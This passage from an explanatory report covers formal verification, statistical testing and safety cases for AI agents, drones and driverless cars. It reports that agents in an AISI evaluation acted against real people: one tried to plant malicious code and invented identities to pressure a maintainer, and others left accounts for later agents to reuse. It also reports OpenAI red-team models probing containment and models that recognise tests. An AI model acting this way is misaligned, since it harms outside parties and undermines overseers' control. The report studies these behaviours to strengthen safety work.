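Let $S$ be the amount the bank has sent Hartmann today and $P$ the amount still pending. The obvious candidate, $S \le 500$, doesn't work. It is true when $S = 300$ and $P = 400$, but the bank may then send the pending money and raise $S$ to 700. The proof needs a stronger statement:

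$$S \ge 0,\quad P \ge 0,\quad S + P \le 500.$$

At the start both amounts are zero, so the statement is true. Each possible step then keeps it true.

| Step | Change | Why the statement stays true |
|---|---|---|
| The gate allows a payment of $a$ | $P$ rises by $a$ | The gate allows it only if $a > 0$ and $S + P + a \le 500$ |
| The gate blocks a payment | None | Both amounts stay the same |
| The bank sends a payment of $a$ | $a$ moves from $P$ to $S$ | The sum stays the same |
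| A payment of $a$ definitely fails | $P$ falls by $a$ | The sum falls, and $a$ was part of $P$ |
| A request times out | None | The money stays pending |
| A new bank day begins | $S$ becomes 0 | The sum can't rise |

Since $P$ is never negative, $S$ never exceeds 500. The proof holds for every recipient and requires no assumptions about the assistant, which may propose any payment at any time.

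Going through the steps also exposes mistakes in the design. If the gate accepted negative amounts, the first row would fail. If it stopped counting pending payments at midnight, the last row would fail. The bank could send a €500 payment at 00:01 that the gate had approved at 23:59, and the gate would then allow another €500 that day.

The proof relies on assumptions that the company has to ensure by other means. Every payment must go through the gate, so nobody may pay Hartmann through the bank's website. The gate must check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step, and its day must end at the same time as the bank's. The bank must send each approved payment only once and for the approved amount. The supplier register must list all of Hartmann's accounts.

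### Calculating where the drone can go

Invariants can be hard to find for a moving machine, so engineers often use reachability analysis instead, which calculates all the states the machine could reach.

Suppose the drone receives the order to brake when its sensors put it 38 metres from the boundary. Its true distance is between 35 and 41 metres, and its speed is between 14 and 15 metres per second. It flies on for 0.4 seconds, then decelerates at 4 to 5 metres per second squared, depending on the wind. The calculation carries these ranges forward. After one second of braking, for example, the drone has slowed by 4 to 5 metres per second, to between 9 and 11.

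| Seconds after the order | Speed (m/s) | Distance from the boundary (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 to 15 | 35 to 41 |
| 0.4 | 14 to 15 | 29 to 35.4 |
| 1.4 | 9 to 11 | 16 to 23.9 |
| 2.4 | 4 to 7 | 7 to 17.4 |
| 3.4 | 0 to 3 | 2 to 15.8 |
| 4.4 | 0 | 0.9 to 15.8 |

The drone always stops at least 0.9 metres inside the line. These six rows cover every combination of position, speed and wind, whereas a simulation would have tested one.

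Such calculations usually over-approximate, so they include some states the drone can't reach. Suppose its route planner slows it steadily from 15 metres per second at 40 metres from the line to 5 metres per second at 10 metres. If the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared with no delay, it can stop before the line from anywhere on this route. But a program that stores only the two ranges (10 to 40 metres, 5 to 15 metres per second) also includes the case where the drone is 10 metres from the line at 15 metres per second. The program raises a false alarm because stopping from that speed would take 28 metres.

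Splitting the route into two equal parts and analysing each separately still gives false alarms, but splitting it into three proves the route safe. The amount of computation grows quickly with more variables, since splitting each of six variables into three parts gives 729 combinations. Engineers accept false alarms because the opposite error, leaving out a state that the drone can reach, could lead them to "prove" that an unsafe route is safe.

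Mehmood and colleagues use reachability analysis during flight. The method requires an accurate model, but they don't consider this overly burdensome because traditional control theory requires one too.

### Model checking

Software moves between separate states, so a program called a model checker can often explore all of them. It generates every state that can follow the starting state, then every state that can follow those, until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a bad state, it prints the steps that led there. Dantas and colleagues call model checking the most common algorithmic basis of the research they surveyed on language-model agents.

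When the two simultaneous €300 payments to Hartmann are made, each copy of the assistant reads the day's total, compares it with the cap and pays. The two copies' six steps can occur in 20 orders, and in 18 of them the payments exceed the cap. An ordinary test might miss the problem for months, because one copy will nearly always finish before the other begins. A model checker finds it immediately because it tries every order.

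The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts, a problem researchers call state explosion. Five copies of the assistant can take their combined 15 steps in 168 million different sequences. If the checker tracks totals in whole euros, one supplier has 502 possible values, three have about 127 million combinations, and ten have about $10^{27}$.

Engineers reduce the number of cases to check by leaving out whatever doesn't affect the property. Ray's reduction to a single recipient does this for the cap. For some rule languages, however, no method can always determine whether the property holds.

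A model checker cannot exhaustively explore the assistant's language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. The checker can instead assume that the assistant might propose any payment at any moment. This includes many proposals that the real assistant would never make, but if the gate enforces the cap for every possible proposal, it also does so for the ones the assistant actually makes.

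### Verifying a neural network

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks directly. A standard example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements and scores five possible pieces of advice. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published ten properties for these networks and a program for checking them. Each property specifies a range for each input and a condition the scores must meet throughout those ranges. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

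Each network has 300 neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one knows which neurons have positive inputs, the rest is a linear problem, but there are $2^{300}$ possible combinations. Modern tools avoid checking most of them by calculating ranges for whole groups of inputs and splitting a group only when the ranges are too wide.

A network with two neurons illustrates this. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

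$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Each term is at most 1, so the range calculation can show only that $y \le 2$. If the tool splits the inputs at zero, one term is zero in each half, and the tool can prove that $y \le 1$.

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which limited each ACAS Xu task to 116 seconds. The competition's networks varied enormously in size.

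| Networks | Parameters | Question for the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Does the certificate hold for every state? |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the advice have the stated property? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Can tiny changes to an image alter its label? |
| Residual networks for images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, with one to 150,528 values changed |

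The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Its score was high enough that it must have solved some tasks for every kind of network in the table. However, VGG-16's 138 million parameters are a poor measure of difficulty, because a task that changes a single value in the image is much easier than one that changes them all. The vision transformers were also unusually small, because their designers had removed layers to make verification feasible.

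Larger networks can be much harder to verify even when they perform the same task. In tests of one image classifier, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 6.6% of the images, compared with 14.3% for a wider version of the same network.

The verification tools can be wrong too. The organisers recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with Claude Code. But the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. Rounding can also cause errors, because many tools model the network with exact arithmetic while the network itself runs with limited precision. A long-term goal of the competition is for tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

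These results are encouraging for small controllers but of little use for the payments assistant, whose language model probably has billions of parameters. A more basic problem is that nobody can describe "all fraudulent invoices" as a range of inputs. Even for images, proving that a label stays the same under small changes doesn't prove that the label was right.

### Verifying the gate instead of the agent

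The gate is a short program with an exact rule, and its proof stays valid when the company replaces the assistant's language model. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach for vehicles and robots. They argue that engineers should focus proofs on components and interfaces they can specify and check independently, and keep the large model out of the trusted core.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the work. A language model turns a request in ordinary language into a Python policy function and a set of formal conditions. The system then checks for ambiguities, which a user or another model resolves, and runs automatically generated tests. Finally, the verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises the code.

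For the payments cap, the conditions could be

$$\{\text{spent} \ge 0,\ \text{amount} > 0\}\ \ \text{policy}\ \ \{\text{allowed} \Rightarrow \text{spent} + \text{amount} \le 500\}.$$

This means that if the statements on the left are true before the function runs, the one on the right is true afterwards. A function that blocks every payment would also satisfy this specification, so the company should add a requirement that the function allow every payment within the cap.

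Nagini proves only that the code meets these conditions. A language model wrote the conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user has to confirm that they express what was intended. This is a serious weakness if users skip that step. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A language model also supplies the function's inputs while the agent runs. If it reads €700 as €70, the verified function will still meet its conditions but approve the wrong amount.

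On the ASB benchmark, VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52% to zero. A simpler defence used a language model to judge each action directly. It also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40% of its tasks, compared with 63% under VeriGuard. The best version of VeriGuard blocked the suspicious tool call and asked the agent for a new plan. A version that only asked for a new plan let 12% of attacks succeed.

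The experiment can't show how much the proofs contributed to security, because when Miculicich and colleagues added the steps one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. On another benchmark, where web agents had to obey rules about which users could do what, VeriGuard with GPT-4o missed 1% of the forbidden actions, and about 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed. The errors presumably came from the conditions or the inputs, which the proof doesn't cover.

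People did more of the work for Cedar, Amazon's policy language. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the developers modeled each main component in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They then proved properties of these models, such as the soundness of the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. While writing the model and the proofs, they found and fixed four bugs in the validator.

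Companies don't run the Lean models, however. The working version of Cedar is written in Rust, partly because few programmers know Lean and the language lacks useful libraries. To check that the two versions agree, the developers run both on random inputs and compare the results. The proofs therefore apply only to the models, and the tests provide strong evidence, but not proof, that the Rust code behaves the same way.

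*Cedar* (2024) also describes how to translate a company's own policies into logic, so that a program can prove whether a rewritten set of policies permits exactly the same requests as the old one. The payments company could use this after reorganising its rules to check that it hadn't accidentally permitted any new requests. The analysis would not detect that the ledger had supplied the wrong total.

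### Combining guarantees from several layers

A proof about the gate covers only one part of the system. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine guarantees for agents that act in the physical world. Each layer has a contract that states what the layer assumes and what it guarantees, with some probability, if those assumptions hold. One layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption.

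In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and bring water where needed. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the house rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide where the robot may act, so it blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

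If the three guarantees hold with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, the chance that all of them hold is at least

$$p_U + p_O + p_F - 2,$$

whether or not the failures are related. With 99% for each layer, at least 97% of tasks are safe. A robot that does 100 tasks a day could therefore still cause up to three unsafe ones a day on average. The layers do not back each other up, because each handles a different danger. Better collision avoidance can't compensate for a plan that breaks the house rules.

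Bensalem and colleagues can also calculate the exact probability that all three guarantees hold. They multiply $p_U$ by the probability that the operational guarantee holds given the user guarantee, and then by the probability that the functional guarantee holds given the other two. But nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities for a language-model agent, because each step depends on the earlier ones and replacing the model makes the old estimates invalid.

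Ordinary contracts also provide no guarantee once an assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would like small violations to weaken the guarantee only a little. This requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which does not exist for the plans that language models write.

They claim that at least three layers are needed because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. This argument is convincing for the robot, but less clearly so for the payments assistant, which has no movements to control and whose gate can look up most of what it needs just before each payment.

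### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to very capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The proof of the payments cap is a small example, with the steps in the table as its world model.

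Critics doubt that anyone can provide the first two components for an AI system that acts freely in the world. In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, he adds, a verifier would need far more accurate data about the state of the world than it could get. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that modelling biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems.

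Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that the world model doesn't have to be complete, and that its level of detail can depend on the specification and on where the system will operate. Where knowledge is lacking, the model should be conservative and allow for more effects than are possible.

This works well for the drone, because engineers can set an upper bound on the wind speed, but much less well for a system that designs new molecules. If nobody can rule out that a molecule is harmful, a conservative model has to include the harm, and the verifier will never approve the molecule. This would be the same kind of false alarm as with the drone's route, but nobody would know how to split the problem into smaller parts.

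Other supporters expect conditions to change. One of them, who co-wrote *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points in a reply to the essay, and accepts that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence that they face big challenges. But he expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. If so, proofs could become more necessary and easier to write, but better mathematical ability wouldn't provide the missing facts about biology.

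*Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, suggests avoiding the neural network altogether. The speaker's team automatically extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it in Python, and proved that it adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. He also wants the law to prohibit artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, as it prohibits the sale of drugs without them.

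In 2026 the programme was still far from its goal for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature that May and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Bensalem and colleagues propose a more modest approach, using layered contracts whose guarantees apply only under conditions certified in advance.

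## Measuring how often the system leaves its envelope

Nobody can yet prove that a language-model agent will stay inside its envelope for a whole task, so developers also run agents many times and count the violations. Such a count is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it could be due to chance.

### What clean runs show

Suppose the payments assistant completes $n$ test batches without a violation. If each batch has the same independent chance $p$ of a violation, the chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

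$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would come out clean.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A company that has tested 299 batches without a violation and sends 250 a year could therefore still see two or three violations a year. If it repairs a fault or replaces the assistant's model, it has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. The test batches also have to resemble real ones, since success on 299 batches of easy invoices is little evidence of how the assistant will handle a forged one.

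The formula assumes that the testers notice every violation. If they notice only a share $d$, the bound rises to about $3/(nd)$. If they miss half of the violations, for example, 299 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of about 2% on the violation rate.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

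AISI counted 19 such actions, but they were clustered in 10 of the 122 runs, so the number of affected runs is a better basis for a rate. That rate is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's method, which suits small counts. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.4%.

Seventeen of the actions came from nine runs of Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

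| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 6.6% |

The pooled 8.2% therefore depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been more than twice as high.

Even the separate rates do not predict how often incidents would occur in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. These conditions could all have raised the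 rate, but nobody has measured by how much. Irregular put incidents in its own security tests at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but its mix of models and tasks was different.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some affected runs may have had a common cause, so the real uncertainty is greater than the intervals show. AISI makes no estimate for other settings. Such an estimate would require running a single model many times with its normal safeguards, correct prompts and no leftovers from earlier runs.

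### Scoring near misses

Counting violations discards most of what a recording contains. Take the drone's rule "speed always below 15 metres per second". One can score a recorded flight by its smallest margin:

$$\rho = \min_t\,\bigl(15 - v(t)\bigr).$$

A flight that peaks at 11 metres per second scores 4, one that peaks at 14.9 scores 0.1, and one that peaks at 15.3 scores −0.3. The first two pass, but if a software update moves the typical score from 4 to 0.1, the operator learns of the problem before any drone breaks the limit.

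Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a language for rules about measurements that change over time. Later researchers added scores of this kind. In the formulas below, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}$ means "at some moment in the next four seconds".

| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 15 m/s | $\mathbf{G}\,(v < 15)$ | The smallest value of $15 - v$ |
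| After a braking order, speed falls to 5 m/s within 4 seconds | $\mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}\,(v \le 5)$ | The largest value of $5 - v$ in those 4 seconds |
| Both | The two joined by "and" | The smaller of the two scores |

Suppose the drone receives a braking order while flying at 15 metres per second and starts to slow 0.4 seconds later. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, its speed four seconds after the order is 0.6 metres per second, and it scores 4.4. If worn motors reduce the braking to 3 metres per second squared, it still passes, with a score of 0.8. At 2.5, it fails, with a score of −1.

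Engineers usually divide each margin by a typical value before combining margins in different units, because a margin of one metre per second may be comfortable while a margin of one metre is alarming. Sensor error also matters. Meeting a speed limit by 0.1 metres per second means little if the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres per second.

The margin is much less informative for the payments cap. If a supplier receives exactly €500, the margin is zero, but nothing has gone wrong, because the gate can count money exactly. The number of payments the gate blocks is a more useful warning. If that number doubles after a change of model, the company is relying on the gate more than before.

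### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary simulation finds very rare failures slowly. Suppose the drone crosses its boundary only when a violent gust coincides with a large position error. If each occurs independently in one flight in 1,000, a million simulated flights would contain one crossing on average.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of a set of conditions $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, the estimated failure rate is

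$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{failed}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If the gust and the position error each occur in half of the simulated flights, a quarter of the flights cross the boundary. Each crossing is weighted by $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four millionths, so the estimate is again one in a million. With a thousand simulated flights, the standard error is about 5% of that estimate.

The answer can be no more accurate than the assumed probabilities. If thunderstorms cause both the gusts and the position errors, the two will often occur together, and the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

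Engineers often don't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues published in 2015, uses reinforcement learning to search for them. They applied it to ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. At every step of a simulated encounter, the program picks a disturbance, such as a turn by the other aircraft. Its reward is higher when the aircraft get closer together and lower when the disturbance is unlikely, so it tends towards the most probable way to produce a collision. The scores from signal temporal logic are useful in such searches because they measure progress towards a failure long before one occurs. The search gives engineers a failure to fix, but it doesn't give them a failure rate, because the number of failures found doesn't show how probable they are in total.

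For language-model agents, other models can search for ways out of the envelope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that try to reach the live internet from inside the training system, cross its security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. If they all fail, that is good evidence that the system would hold against attackers of similar ability and budget, but weaker evidence about the next model.

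### Breaking parts on purpose

A monitor may work until the component it depends on breaks. Fault injection means deliberately breaking components, in a copy of the system or under close supervision, and watching what happens.

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The payment ledger goes offline | The gate blocks the payment and puts it in a queue |
| The ledger returns yesterday's totals | The gate notices the old date and blocks |
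| The gate crashes after reserving money but before paying | The money stays reserved, and a retry doesn't pay twice |
| The drone's position reading freezes in flight | The monitor notices that the position and speed disagree, and the drone lands |
| Two false sensor spikes arrive 1.2 seconds apart, as on Qantas Flight 72 | The flight software ignores both |
| The monitor's own program stops | A separate timer misses its regular signal and starts the fallback |

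Testers most easily forget the last row, because a broken monitor and a well-behaved agent both result in no alarms. A company can also measure how well a working monitor detects violations by planting some. If it catches all 59 of 59 varied violations, the formula for clean runs gives a miss rate below 5% for violations of that kind. The people who answer the alarms should not know when to expect a test.

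AISI had no monitor designed to watch its evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but no alarm came until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. A harmless test connection to an out-of-scope website before the first run would probably have exposed this gap. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

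### What miles on the road can establish

Automated cars have by far the largest operating record of any system discussed here. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the US averages for human drivers, 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

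| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is better than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row applies the 3/n rule to miles instead of runs. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles, and concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

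A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has reached the smaller of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records for the same areas, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
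| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

There were about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, chance affects the estimate, but not enough to change the conclusion. If the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. An improvement this large is much easier to detect than RAND's 20%.

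At RAND's national average, about three people would have died over 271 million miles. The zero-event calculation no longer applies to deaths. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Waymo was apparently not to blame, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With even one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

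### Independent checks and criticism of the Waymo figures

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only crashes that a driver would typically report to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers read 736 reports from 2021 to 2024, from all companies, and judged 22% of them serious enough to count. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower than human drivers', close to Waymo's own figure.

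The result varied by city, so a company can't assume that its average will hold in a new one. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

Critics have two main objections to the benchmark. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. It also includes old cars, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who say the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that the whole population of drivers is the right benchmark for measuring the effect on today's roads, and it mentions a further comparison, with the insurer Swiss Re, that uses drivers of the latest cars. Both sides have a point because they are asking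 different questions, but for a city deciding whether to admit the taxis, the average driver seems the more relevant comparison.

Road types may explain part of the difference. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's adjustment accounts for location but not time of day.

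A more serious limitation is that crash data miss some of the times a car leaves its envelope. The Arizona Daily Star reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The federal data contained no crash of that kind in Phoenix, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem there. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that combined safety statistics can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do the same for human drivers. If a taxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison does not count the taxi as involved, whether software or a person was driving it.

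The miles also come from many versions of the software. If a new version had a fault that caused a bad crash every 100 million miles, Waymo, which has recently driven about 50 million miles a quarter, would have one of these crashes roughly every six months. Crashes that frequent would reveal the fault, but only after people had been hurt.

Outsiders can check all this only because Waymo publishes its mileage. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, adds that reading each crash report by hand will become impossible as the fleets grow. The study's results are still strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the streets where they have driven. There is much less evidence about deaths, freeways and snow.

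### Succeeding every time

A success rate averaged over many tasks hides whether an agent is dependable. The τ-bench benchmark introduced a measure called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of $k$ attempts. If testers run each task $n$ times and the agent succeeds $c$ times, they estimate it by averaging

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the tasks. The older measure pass@k requires only one success in $k$ attempts. It suits a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, but a customer gets only one refund decision.

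Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time and have very different pass^8 scores. If the first always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 60%. If the second has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt, its pass^8 is $0.6^8$, or about 1.7%. The first agent is easier to manage, because the company can send the tasks that agent fails to a person.

When τ-bench appeared in 2024, GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. The airline agent that Reddy and colleagues tested with gates had a pass^5 of 26%. Its average success rate was 42%, which would have given a pass^5 of 1.3% if every task had been equally hard, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Both agents used older models, and a stronger model would presumably do better.

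One weakness of pass^k is that it treats all failures alike. If the payments assistant refers an invoice to a person unnecessarily, it wastes a few minutes, but if it pays a thief, the company may lose the full amount. The company should therefore count breaches of its limits separately from unfinished work.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar distinction into its scoring of language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. Each proposed action has to pass five groups of checks, on matters such as the evidence behind it, the model's authority and the predicted physical effect. An action that fails any of them gets no score, so a good diagnosis can't make up for an action the model had no authority to take. Holding back or asking for help can count as a correct answer. Misra and colleagues claim only that a pass shows one action met one version of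 the rules for one plant, not that the model or the plant is safe.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

The company with the payments assistant may now have a proof about the gate, a few hundred clean test batches, a list of injected faults and a year of bank statements. None of these alone shows that the assistant is safe enough to use. Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context.

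The argument starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones, until there is evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Sign that the claim has become false |
|---|---|---|
| The gate never approves more than €500 per recipient per day | Proof of the gate's rule; tests of the working program | A generated test sequence breaks the cap |
| Every payment goes through the gate | The assistant's credentials work nowhere else; attempts to get round the gate fail | The bank lists a payment that the gate has no record of |
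| The ledger matches the bank | Fault injection; weekly reconciliation | A difference that remains after a day |
| The supplier register contains only real suppliers | A phone call for each new account | A supplier reports a missing payment |

The third column is easy to leave out, but it shows when the company should stop relying on the argument. The proof in the first row is useless if the second claim is false, and only the operating record is likely to show that the claim is false.

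UL 4600, a 2020 standard for automated vehicles and similar products, is based on this approach. It requires the developer to write a safety case, address a long list of hazards or explain why they don't apply, and have the result independently assessed. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation that show whether a claim still holds. It sets no required mileage or maximum crash rate. Koopman, the critic of combined statistics, led the writing of the first version. Waymo similarly uses a safety case to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release, and then uses crash data to check whether that process was sound.

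Zheng and colleagues want tests and proofs to correct each other within such an argument. A failed test can expose a wrong assumption in a proof, and a proved property can become a monitor that runs during operation. They recommend keeping the stated assumptions under version control and updating them with the model, so that nobody relies on evidence about an older version.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending the practice to the training of its most advanced models. Agents had already broken out of tests and attacked outside systems that year, so assessing the risk only at release was too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north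 star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover a model's training, containment and monitoring. Developers should store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them, and a live monitor should alert a person and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and a model that exceeds a set threshold may not go forward. This last measure matters for every test in this section, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will produce clean runs that don't show how it behaves in real work.

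The guidelines do not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the decision.

Safety cases can fail badly when the people writing them already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had already flown for 30 years.
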